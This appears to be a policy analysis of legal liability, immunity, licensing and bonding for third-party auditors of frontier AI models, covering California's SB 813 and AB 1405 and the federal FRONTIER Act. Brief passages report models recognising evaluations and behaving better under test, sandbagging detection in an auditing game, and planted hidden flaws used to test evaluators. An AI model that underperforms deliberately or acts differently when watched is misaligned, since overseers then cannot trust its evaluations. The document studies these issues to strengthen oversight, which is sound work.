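An amended version of California's SB 813 proposed that private bodies certify AI models, and the certificate would have protected developers in court. That protection shrank over successive versions of the bill, which are collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

| Version | What a certificate or audit would do when someone sued the developer |
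|---|---|
| First AI version | Give the developer a defence that could defeat the claim |
| Next version | Make the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless the claimant proved otherwise |
| January 2026 | Nothing, because the bill now created a standards commission instead |
| Enacted in September 2026 | Count as evidence that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

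The early versions protected developers but not the bodies that certified them. That protection worsens the conflict of interest created when developers pay their own certifiers. If a developer expected to pay $100 million in damages over several years, a certificate that defeated those claims would be worth up to that amount, so the developer would pay a lenient certifier far more than the cost of an assessment. Victims who could not sue the developer would also have a stronger reason to sue the certifier, as many women did after the implant maker PIP went bankrupt.

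Immunity for auditors, unlike a shield for developers, leaves the developer liable. If a law combined the two, victims might have nobody left to sue, which is the gap Brundage and colleagues warned about. The FRONTIER Act contains no shield for developers, and California has now abandoned its own.

The rule California enacted could make auditors more careful even when nobody sues them, because a careless auditor could lose its reputation when a developer is sued. The developer will want to show that it passed an audit, and the claimant's lawyers will then want to examine how the auditor reached its conclusion and point out any poor work.

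SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, which must take account of false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor record-keeping. Developers may pay IVOs market rates but need not hire one, and the state must announce that it does not endorse any AI system. An IVO that lost its designation would lose only what clients were willing to pay for that designation.

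Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). From 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit without registering (CalMatters, 2026, *AB 1405*). Covered audits are those that check the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so the rule probably won't apply to a voluntary test of what a model can do. According to the July committee analysis, California had never required independent AI audits, so there may be few audits to regulate when the register begins.

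AB 1405's independence rules are more detailed than Illinois's. An auditor may not evaluate a system that it helped to design, and may not assign staff who worked on that system for the developer in the past 12 months. Legislators weakened the rule on taking jobs with the developer. An earlier version barred an auditor from doing so for 12 months after the audit, but the final text bars individuals only from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. An employee who hopes to join the developer afterward therefore still has a reason to please it.

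Under AB 1405, the state can remove an auditor from the register for any violation, but must first give it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The state passes complaints about accountants to their professional board. AB 1405 sets no fine of its own, but it may still expose bad work because it lets anyone report misconduct, protects auditors' employees who do so, and makes auditors keep the evidence behind their results for ten years. The FRONTIER Act requires only five years, which could be too short for cases as slow as NMC Health or Brumadinho.

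Other states have moved more cautiously. TechNet, a technology trade group that opposed SB 813, cited an IVO bill in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut because it feared that developers would face conflicting standards. One proposal before the Virginia General Assembly would have had a state agency license IVOs. The law that Virginia's governor approved in April 2026, listed in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026), instead directs a legislative commission to study whether such a scheme is feasible, according to PolicyRisk.

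### What the FRONTIER Act's immunity covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

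The bill would override much of what the states have done by barring them from imposing their own rules on developers about catastrophic-risk audits. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the Illinois act as a target. California's rules for auditors might survive, because the ban concerns new duties for developers.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets two main thresholds, measured over three years. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would need an annual compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would also need an independent verification organization (IVO). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. They would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

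Section 5(q) makes an IVO immune from lawsuits over any loss related to a catastrophe involving a model it assessed while licensed. A catastrophe is, roughly, a single incident in which certain kinds of AI behaviour, such as a cyberattack without human oversight, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. The only exception is for people killed or seriously injured because of the IVO's "willful misconduct".

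| What happens | Could the injured party sue the IVO? |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills someone after a careless report | No |
| A catastrophe kills someone after a deliberately false report | Only by proving willful misconduct |
| A catastrophe destroys a company's property after a deliberately false report | No |
| A smaller accident injures ten people after a careless report | The immunity does not seem to apply, so ordinary law decides |
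| A harsh report costs the developer customers, and no catastrophe happens | The immunity does not seem to apply, so ordinary law decides |

The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects the makers of vaccines and other products used in health emergencies. The claimant must show that the IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The last condition could excuse some deliberate lies, because an IVO that hid a dangerous flaw to keep a client could argue that, like the engineers at Brumadinho, it had thought a disaster very unlikely.

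Claimants would also have to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil suits. They could not demand the IVO's documents until it had had a chance to seek dismissal and the judge had ruled on any such request. So a family would have to set out a convincing account of deliberate wrongdoing before seeing internal messages like those that helped the councils in the Bathurst case. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the 2005 law at least created a fund to compensate people with serious injuries.

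Section 5(o) forbids an IVO to knowingly misrepresent or omit anything material in its reports. The ban carries no fine, because the list of violations that lead to fines covers only developers. An IVO that lied could lose its licence. It might also face prosecution under a separate federal law against lying to government agencies, since it sends its reports directly to one.

The compliance auditor gets no immunity. Its risk of liability is lower because it checks only whether the developer followed its own framework, but victims of a catastrophe could still sue it for negligence. On a literal reading, a firm that did both the compliance audit and the IVO assessment for one developer would be immune for both, because the immunity depends on having assessed the model as an IVO and covers all claims over the catastrophe. This would give licensed firms an advantage in the market for compliance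 audits. An IVO may also hire a smaller specialist organisation to do part of an assessment. That organisation "shall stand in the place of" the IVO, but the bill does not specify whether it is also immune.

### Would auditors do the work without immunity?

The best argument for immunity is that a market for IVOs does not yet exist and might never form without immunity. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers do not need an IVO until a year after the government first licenses one that can take on clients. If the legal risk kept every qualified firm from applying, the requirement would never begin. The rating agencies' refusal in 2010 stopped bond sales, but a refusal by AI auditors would not hurt developers, so there might be little pressure to fix it.

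Immunity would matter most to rich firms. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that a court would hold an IVO responsible for a $10 billion catastrophe. A firm that could pay the full amount would face an average cost of $10 million a year. METR, with about $71 million in donor commitments, could lose no more than that, so its average cost would be $71,000 a year. A nonprofit might still refuse, because a lawsuit could end its other work and its insurance might exclude AI. But on these numbers, immunity would do more to bring in large accounting and consulting firms than the specialists who already test frontier models.

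Immunity could also make reports more useful. An IVO that cannot be held liable for a catastrophe has less reason to hedge every conclusion the way accountants do. It can also admit an earlier mistake without giving victims' lawyers strong evidence to use against it.

The bill does little for an auditor who wants to write a harsh first report, though supporters might argue that immunity frees auditors to report bad news. The developer is the most likely to sue over such a report, and might claim that it lost customers or investors because of false criticism. The immunity covers only losses connected with a catastrophe, so it would protect an IVO from the victims of a careless clean report but would not block the developer's suit.

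### What immunity would take away

Critics can cite evidence that auditors of company accounts are more careful when investors can easily sue them. Developers' trade groups have made a similar case. In a letter opposing AB 1405, which the Assembly committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups wanted a framework that would make AI auditors "subject to reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. They also described today's AI auditing profession as virtually non-existent. Both points are reasonable, but strict liability could keep such a small profession from growing, which would suit companies that do not want audits.

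The loss of deterrence is probably smaller than it looks. Neither accountants nor the engineers at Brumadinho seem to have responded much to unlikely losses, and a catastrophe that kills more than 50 people is an unlikely event for any one IVO. Most evaluators could also pay only a small part of the damages.

Immunity also has drawbacks unrelated to deterrence. Victims would lose a possible source of compensation, which matters if the developer cannot pay. The public would lose a way to learn how auditors work. Much of what outsiders know about the rating agencies' failures comes from documents that lawsuits and investigations exposed. The public would see IVO reports only in redacted form, and the bill exempts the government's copies from freedom-of-information requests.

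A narrower immunity could bring auditors into the market while leaving the public better protected. Congress could protect auditors who make honest mistakes but let people sue over deliberate lies and gross negligence, including for lost property. It could cap damages for gross negligence so that firms could still get insurance, and bar developers from suing over an IVO's good-faith criticism. The current bill protects an IVO that knowingly lies before a $2 billion cyberattack in which nobody is hurt, and that protection seems unlikely to help recruit honest auditors.

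### Losing the licence instead

Supporters of the bill rely on the threat of losing the licence to keep IVOs careful. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, praises the government's power to revoke it "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field". Section 3(c) requires the Under Secretary to write rules mandating revocation if models the IVO verified fail to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

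The government can act before anyone is hurt, whereas a lawsuit requires a victim with money and a lawyer. The government can also read the unredacted report and the papers behind it. Section 5(h) lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The bill permits, but does not require, the Under Secretary to order these assessments at random and give them to a different IVO, which would resemble the re-tests in Gujarat.

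For a specialist, a licence would work like the bond of future fees that DeAngelo described for accountants. Suppose licensed work is an IVO's only source of profit, and one developer accounts for a share w of it. The IVO finds a fault, and expects to lose that developer if it reports it. If it stays silent, there is a chance d that the government finds out and revokes its licence, which would cost it everything. Honesty pays when

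d ≥ w.

An IVO with five equal clients would report the fault if it thought the chance of discovery was at least 20%. The chance would have to be at least 50% with two clients and 100% with one. Only a handful of developers are likely to meet the bill's highest threshold, so most IVOs would have very few clients.

The threat of losing its licence would deter a firm less if it also sold other services to the developer. If a consulting firm expected $20 million in future profit from licensed assessments and $50 million from other services to the same developer, even certain revocation would cost it less than losing the client. Independence rules would have to exclude such firms, but few others may be large enough to do the work.

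Revocation could also punish good auditors, because it depends on whether the model failed rather than whether the IVO was careless. In the first section's illustrative figures, a careful IVO misses a serious fault in one report out of 100, a careless one misses a serious fault in six out of 100, and 30% of missed faults are later discovered. An IVO with four clients would write at least 80 reports in ten years. If the risks were independent, the careful IVO would have about a 21% chance of losing its licence over 80 reports, compared with 77% for the careless one. Reports on the same developer overlap, so the real figures would probably be lower. IVOs would still have a reason to be careful, but a firm deciding whether to enter the market would have to accept a substantial risk of closure even if it did good work. Strict revocation could therefore bring back some of the refusals that immunity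 is meant to prevent.

An IVO could reduce this risk by listing every weakness it could imagine, recommending a fix for each, and pointing to its report if the model failed. A developer that received 200 recommendations every six months might not notice the two that mattered. Rating agencies seem to have protected themselves in a similar way after 2010, by issuing harsher ratings.

The Under Secretary may also hesitate to revoke a licence, as prosecutors hesitated to indict KPMG. If only three firms were licensed, revoking the largest firm's licence could leave developers without an assessor for months. The bill's standard for an acceptable model is that its benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and an IVO could also dispute that judgement for years. The bill allows expert panels to advise on such decisions, and the rules may require an IVO to take corrective action instead of closing.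 But the bill does not let the government fine an IVO, so there is no moderate financial penalty for an ordinary careless report. It also does not bar the people behind a revoked IVO from applying again under a new name, although the rules could.

Revocation is therefore only a partial substitute for liability. It could deter a specialist auditor with several clients from hiding a known fault, if the government checks the auditor's work. It would do much less to control an audit firm with one dominant client, and it is too severe a penalty for everyday mistakes.

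### Reporting one's own mistake

Under section 5(i), an IVO must tell the government and the developer within seven days if new information, new model abilities or changes to the model lead it to decide that its earlier clean finding no longer holds. The developer then has another seven days to explain what it will do, and the IVO must give its opinion on whether that is enough.

Immunity makes this duty easier to fulfil, because victims of a catastrophe cannot use the admission to win damages for carelessness. But the rule on licences discourages the IVO from admitting errors. An IVO might pass a model in March, then discover in June that it set up a test wrongly and missed the model's ability to help with a biological weapon. Flagging a fault in a later report can save the licence only if the failure happened because the developer didn't fix the fault, and not because of "any deficiency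 in the IVO's assessment". Admitting the error would therefore give the government grounds to revoke the IVO's licence.

The seven days start only when the IVO "determines" that its finding no longer holds. A team that suspects a mistake could put off investigating, or describe the fault as a new ability that appeared after the March assessment. If nobody repeated the original test, the government would have trouble proving otherwise.

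Congress could fix this by letting an IVO keep its licence when it promptly reports its own honest mistake, unless the mistakes keep recurring. The IVO might still have to repeat the assessment at its own expense, but that would be a much smaller penalty than it would face if caught hiding the mistake.

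## A worked design: a bond for an AI evaluator

This contract is an illustration. No evaluator is known to have signed one like it, and its sums are assumptions unless a source is named. An evaluator spends four months testing one frontier model and the developer's safeguards, for a fee of $1.2 million from a common fund. When it delivers its report, it puts up a bond of about $1.9 million for six months. It loses the bond if it acted dishonestly, or if a second team repeats its tests and gets clearly different results. It does not automatically lose the bond for missing a danger that someone discovers later.

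### What the evaluator promises to check

Nobody can enforce a bond unless the evaluator has promised something specific. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor examined and how far it relied on the developer's claims.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, through a programming interface, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
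| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | A partial view inside key systems, internal records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; a determined cover-up | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff | Deception that involves tampered monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

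Brundage and colleagues call these costs loose estimates. In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

The example contract is for an AAL-2 audit. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the developer's statements on trust, so an error in its report may be the developer's fault. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, and re-runs a sample of the developer's tests. In one of the paper's example conclusions for this level, the auditor states that it reproduced the developer's internal capability tests and confirmed that the developer followed its release rules, and a second team could check both claims.

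### Misconduct, failed repeats and later harm

Three kinds of fault in an evaluator's report might justify taking the evaluator's money. They differ in how easy they are to prove and how often an honest evaluator would pay for them.

| Trigger | Who could prove it | How fast | How often an honest evaluator would pay | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct, such as altered or withheld results or hidden payments | Anyone with the test logs or payment records, including a whistleblower | Weeks, once the records come to light | Almost never | The whole bond and a ban on further work |
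| A result that fails re-performance | A second team with the same access | Within six months | After 2% of repeats, or 0.4% of engagements | The whole bond |
| A missed danger that appears later | Anyone can report the danger, but showing that the evaluator was careless takes an investigation | Months or years, if ever | In about 1.2% of engagements, if every such case brought a penalty | None unless an investigation finds misconduct |

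To make misconduct easier to prove, the evaluator would register its test plan before starting, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. It would also give the bond's holder a digital fingerprint of its raw logs, so that any later change could be detected. Hidden payments are harder to detect without a whistleblower or bank records.

The 1.2% for later harm comes from the first section's illustrative figures. It is the sum of a 0.3% chance that a missed fault comes to light and a 0.9% chance of wrongful blame.

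*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a penalty of this kind for people who review skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. At least five auditors vote on whether a skill is safe. If an incident follows within a monitoring period, everyone who voted "safe" loses a fixed sum, and those who voted "unsafe" share the money. A short monitoring period may be reasonable for a small package that rarely changes. For a frontier model, a short period would end before most harm appeared, and a long one would punish evaluators for faults the developer introduced afterward, because these models change so often.

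Under the illustrative contract, later harm is therefore a reason to inspect the evaluator's files. The evaluator keeps its money if the logs show that it carried out the registered plan and reported the results honestly.

### How much honest results vary

A repeat is fair only if an honest evaluator would usually get the same result twice. *EigenAI* can require a byte-for-byte match, but tests of AI agents need some tolerance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 set-ups ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. Depending on the set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results varied even at a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model give the same answer every time.

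These results help to set the tolerance. Suppose that a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Two honest runs would then differ by more than 5 points just under 2% of the time, so a 5-point tolerance would give about the error rate in the table. A 3-point tolerance would fail about 16% of honest repeats. If each team averaged five runs, the tolerance could shrink to just over 2 points with the same error rate. With single runs, a test with 100 tasks instead of 500 would need a tolerance of about 11 points. Small differences therefore take many tasks or runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that it takes about nine runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

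An evaluator should not lose its bond over one task, because results on single tasks vary much more between runs than overall scores do. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 computer tasks five times. Its score had a standard deviation of 1.79 points, and it got full marks on the same 42 tasks every time. A mid-range model in *AgentLens* (2026) had an even steadier overall score, with a standard deviation of 0.94 points out of 100 over five runs, but on 16 of the 32 test scenarios it passed in some runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1 over three runs from the same starting point.

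The result also depends on the number of attempts. One model tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Two honest evaluators could therefore report very different abilities for the same model. For a dangerous ability, succeeding once in five attempts may be enough to cause harm, so the registered plan has to fix the number of attempts and how to count them.

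A change of scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and turns its answers into actions, can make an even bigger difference. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that repeat entries with the same model and scaffold on a programming leaderboard had a median spread of 5.4 points, compared with 15.6 points for models that appeared with several scaffolds. A scaffold can also change while keeping the same name. Three entries that listed the same model and scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

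Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how consistently tests rank AI systems, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly consistent. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of models alone, which should hold across scaffolds, scored between 0.148 and 0.841, and even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised those scores by less than 0.1. The second team therefore has to use the evaluator's exact scaffold, and the developer has to keep the tested version of the model available for six months.

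### What a matching repeat can miss

Repeating an evaluation with the same scaffold would not reveal that the evaluator had chosen a poor one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. If a careless evaluator had used the weaker scaffold, a second team with the same files would have confirmed the lower score. A better scaffold also does not always move safety scores in the same direction; *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the effect depended on the benchmark.

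The second team would therefore re-run some of the evaluator's tests from the original files, and then build its own versions of others from the registered plan. The plan would specify which tools to try and how much time to spend improving them. The independently built tests would need a wider tolerance, because two competent teams might follow the plan in slightly different ways.

Both teams could also be wrong for the same reason. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better then than they would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the think tank IAPS, cites British government tests in which a model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. If a model behaves well in the original test and the repeat because it recognises both, the evaluator keeps its bond even though its conclusion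 is wrong.

Bad behaviour in a test can also be hard to interpret, because the model may have believed that no real people were involved. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating it as important evidence of a problem anyway. The contract should require evaluators to report such cases, and should not penalise them if a second team interprets the same logs differently.

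### How large the bond has to be

Suppose that an evaluator can save $300,000 by working carelessly. Let r be the share of engagements that a second team repeats, x the share of careless work that fails a repeat, and y the share of careful work that fails. If c is the saving and B is the bond, careful work pays when

r × (x − y) × B ≥ c.

If 20% of engagements are repeated, x is 80% and y is 2%, carelessness raises the chance of losing the bond by 15.6 percentage points. The bond must then be at least $300,000 / 0.156, or about $1.9 million. A careful evaluator would wrongly lose it in 0.4% of engagements, an average loss of about $7,700 per engagement.

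In the first section, deterring the same carelessness through later harm required a $20 million penalty. Carelessness raised the chance of that penalty by only 1.5 percentage points, because a real fault had to come to light first. A repeat evaluation can expose careless work even if the model is safe, so it is about ten times as likely to catch the evaluator, and a penalty about a tenth as large is enough. The average wrongful loss falls even more, from $240,000 to $7,700, because a second team's results distinguish careful from careless work much better than a later accident does.

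The result depends heavily on that ability, and nobody has measured it for AI evaluations. The next table keeps the share of repeats at 20%.

| Careless work that fails a repeat | Careful work that fails | Bond needed | Average wrongful loss per engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | $1.9 million | $7,700 |
| 80% | 10% | $2.1 million | $43,000 |
| 40% | 2% | $3.9 million | $16,000 |
| 40% | 10% | $5 million | $100,000 |
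| 20% | 10% | $15 million | $300,000 |

In the last row, an honest evaluator would lose as much on average as it could save by being careless, so it would probably refuse the work. The 80% figure is plausible for an evaluator that invented results or skipped most of its runs, but it is probably too high for one that followed the plan without much effort or imagination.

Repeating more engagements allows a smaller bond but doesn't reduce the average wrongful loss, because careful evaluators would lose the bond more often. If a second team repeated half of all engagements instead of 20%, the bond could fall to about $770,000. If each repeat costs $300,000, the average cost of repeats per engagement would rise from $60,000 to $150,000.

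An honest evaluator could still lose $1.9 million because of one unlucky repeat. The contract could require another team to confirm a failure before the evaluator loses any money. If errors in the two repeats were independent, only 0.04% of careful work would fail both, compared with 64% of careless work. The bond would rise to about $2.3 million, and the average wrongful loss would fall below $200. In practice, the same problem, such as an unnoticed change in the model, might spoil both repeats, so the improvement would be smaller.

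### Why the developer should not choose the evaluator

A bond that deters careless work may be much too small to deter a lie. Suppose, as in the first section, that an evaluator would lose $3 million in future business by reporting a fault it has found. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the evaluation is repeated and an 80% chance that the repeat exposes the omission. The bond would have to be almost $19 million for the expected loss from staying silent to match the $3 million. Records and whistleblowers would raise the chance of being caught, but an evaluator might still think the risk worth taking.

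Reducing what the evaluator loses by being honest would be cheaper. In the illustrative contract, the fund pays the fee and assigns evaluators at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat, so the developer cannot punish a harsh report by hiring someone else. If the developer still chose its evaluator, a $1.9 million bond could deter laziness but not favouritism. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry as possible sources of the money, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence on which works best.

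### Who could afford the bond

METR could easily afford a single bond, since $1.9 million is less than 3% of its roughly $71 million in donor commitments. If it did ten engagements a year and each bond stayed locked for six months, it would have about $9.6 million tied up at any time, or 14% of those commitments. A $20 million bond against later harm would have to stay locked for much longer. If each one were locked for five years, METR would need $1 billion to work at the same pace.

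Smaller evaluators would struggle to post a bond. If each of Apollo Research's 15 to 20 employees costs $300,000 a year (a guess), one bond would equal a third to almost half of its annual budget. University researchers, whom Brundage and colleagues see as a promising source of new auditors, could rarely post any bond. They could work as subcontractors under a lead auditor that posts the bond and takes responsibility for the whole report.

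The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, but forfeiting its bond would only move public money from one account to another. The institute would be more useful as the second team, because it does not compete with private evaluators for fees.

A guarantor could post the bond for a small evaluator. At a hypothetical price of 3% a year, six months of cover would cost about $29,000. The guarantor would recover any forfeited money from the evaluator, so it would probably ask for collateral or refuse firms with few assets. A foundation might instead absorb part of the loss, but this would weaken the evaluator's incentive to be careful. If the foundation absorbed three-quarters, the evaluator would risk only $480,000, enough to deter corner-cutting that saves up to $75,000. The developer should never be the guarantor, because it could then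 threaten to withdraw its support from a critical evaluator.

Insurance raises a similar problem. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, calls for specialist insurance for AI auditors. Such a policy could usefully pay for legal defence and for claims over honest mistakes, but if it also refunded a forfeited bond, the forfeit would cost the evaluator little. The contract would therefore ban the evaluator from insuring the bond itself.

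### Stopping evaluators from promising less

An evaluator with money at risk has a reason to report only what it can easily defend, and badly written audit rules make this easier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools. The required audits appear to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

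In this illustrative contract, the fund would set the scope before assigning an evaluator. The report would have to cover the four kinds of risk in Brundage and colleagues' framework: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, weak information security, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each, the evaluator would have to give its findings or explain why it did not look, so that it could not quietly drop the test most likely to find a problem.

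The report would also state its assurance level on the first page. An evaluator that spent three weeks testing a model through an API could not present its work as AAL-2. If the second team found that the evaluator had skipped work required at the stated level, the evaluator could lose its bond even if every number in the report was correct.

Developers, too, can narrow an audit by withholding access. The report would list every request the developer refused and explain which conclusions the refusals affected. Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a developer refuses access without a good reason. An evaluator that reported "insufficient evidence" and gave its reasons would keep its bond, so it would not have to guess.

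For each kind of risk it examined, the evaluator would have to include some results that a second team could repeat, and that team would choose which to check. A false alarm would count against the evaluator as much as a missed problem, so it could not protect itself by exaggerating dangers.

### Who holds the money and who decides

A bank or public body with no ties to either side would hold the bond in cash or short-term government debt. The fund could order a repeat at any time in the first three months, so the evaluator would not know early that it was safe. The second team would have six weeks to finish, the evaluator would have two weeks to respond, and a panel of three experts would then have a month to decide. The evaluator would get its money back after six months unless someone had proved misconduct or a failed repeat. It would still owe the same sum if misconduct came to light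 within five years, but someone might have to sue to collect it.

The panel would decide whether the second team followed the plan and whether the results differed by more than the agreed tolerance. It would not vote on whether the model was safe. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a platform where people who write AI tests could lose collateral for malicious tests or for "systematic deviation from consensus". The consensus rule could punish the only evaluator to notice a flaw, as UMA's voting system can.

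The forfeited money would pay for future repeats. *EigenAI* and *Benchmarking is Broken* would both give some of it to people who check the work or contribute honestly. This encourages checking, but it would also give a second team a reason to declare a failure. The developer shouldn't receive any of the money either, because it could then profit by attacking a harsh report.

An evaluator about to lose $1.9 million might try to bribe the panel. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of economic systems for AI agents, points out that an evaluator without a bond has only its expected future work to lose, so a newcomer is very cheap to corrupt. It proposes drawing evaluators at random and making each post a bond. Suppose that each panel member also posts a bond of $500,000 and has a 50% chance of losing it for a dishonest vote. Bribing two of the three would cost at least $500,000, far less than the evaluator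 stands to lose. To match that loss, the members' bonds would have to be almost four times as large, which few experts would accept. Salaried officials would probably be a better choice because they could lose their careers or face prosecution for taking a bribe.

### Lawsuits outside the contract

The developer would give up its right to sue over a critical report written in good faith. Brundage and colleagues note that developers could make promises like this without waiting for a law, and could also agree not to suspend the accounts of people testing their systems. To be protected, an auditor would have to show that it had followed agreed conditions, such as handling sensitive information properly.

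The contract could not stop people who never signed it from suing. Fathom argues that open-ended liability discourages evaluators from entering the market. A legislature could offer the narrower immunity suggested for the FRONTIER Act only to evaluators who had posted a bond. Brundage and colleagues also want a regulator, modelled on the one that oversees American accountants, that could inspect AI auditors' work, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. A private bond could provide some discipline until such a body exists, but it would not compensate victims.

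### Planting flaws to test the evaluators

Repeating a test works best when it has a fixed procedure. Much of an AI evaluation is an open-ended search, and Brown says repeatable tests for AI agents are very difficult to design because agents can face so many different situations. A better way to measure the quality of a search is to hide a known flaw in a special copy of the model and see whether the evaluator finds it. Truebit also plants errors, but it does so to give people a reason to check calculations.

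There is a precedent in the "auditing game" that AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, published in December 2025. In an auditing game, one team gives some models a hidden behaviour and another team tries to find it. AISI's game tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

Missing a planted flaw would be a poor reason to take an evaluator's bond. Suppose that 20% of engagements contained a planted flaw, and that careful evaluators found 90% of them while careless ones found 40%, as in the first section. The bond would have to be $3 million, and a careful evaluator would wrongly lose an average of $60,000 per engagement. The fund could instead publish each evaluator's record and stop assigning work to those that did badly. If it required evaluators to find at least four out of five planted flaws, a careful one would fail about 8% of the time and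 a careless one would pass about 9% of the time.

The flaws would have to resemble real ones, or evaluators would learn to search only for the artificial kind. The developer would have to help create the flaws, so one of its employees could tell a friendly evaluator where to look. Each altered copy would also need strict security so that nobody released it by mistake.

### When an evaluator finds its own mistake

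Suppose an evaluator discovers, a month after publishing, that it set up a test wrongly. If it stays silent, there is a 16% chance that a repeat of the test would expose the mistake and the evaluator would lose its bond, for an average loss of about $308,000. If admitting the mistake also cost the whole bond, the evaluator would keep quiet.

Under the illustrative contract, an evaluator that corrects an honest mistake keeps its bond but must publish the correction promptly and redo the affected test at its own expense, up to $100,000. Correcting the report would then cost the evaluator less than staying silent, as long as it expected the correction to lose it less than about $208,000 in other business. An expected loss that small is realistic only if the fund assigns the work and does not count a prompt correction against the evaluator.

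The evaluator has to make the correction before the fund orders a repeat. Otherwise it could work carelessly and admit mistakes only when it learned that someone was about to check. The protection would not apply if the logs showed that the evaluator had claimed to run tests it had skipped, because that is misconduct. Knowingly hiding a mistake would also be misconduct, so an evaluator that hid one for six months would still owe the money if emails showing that it knew were found in the next few years.
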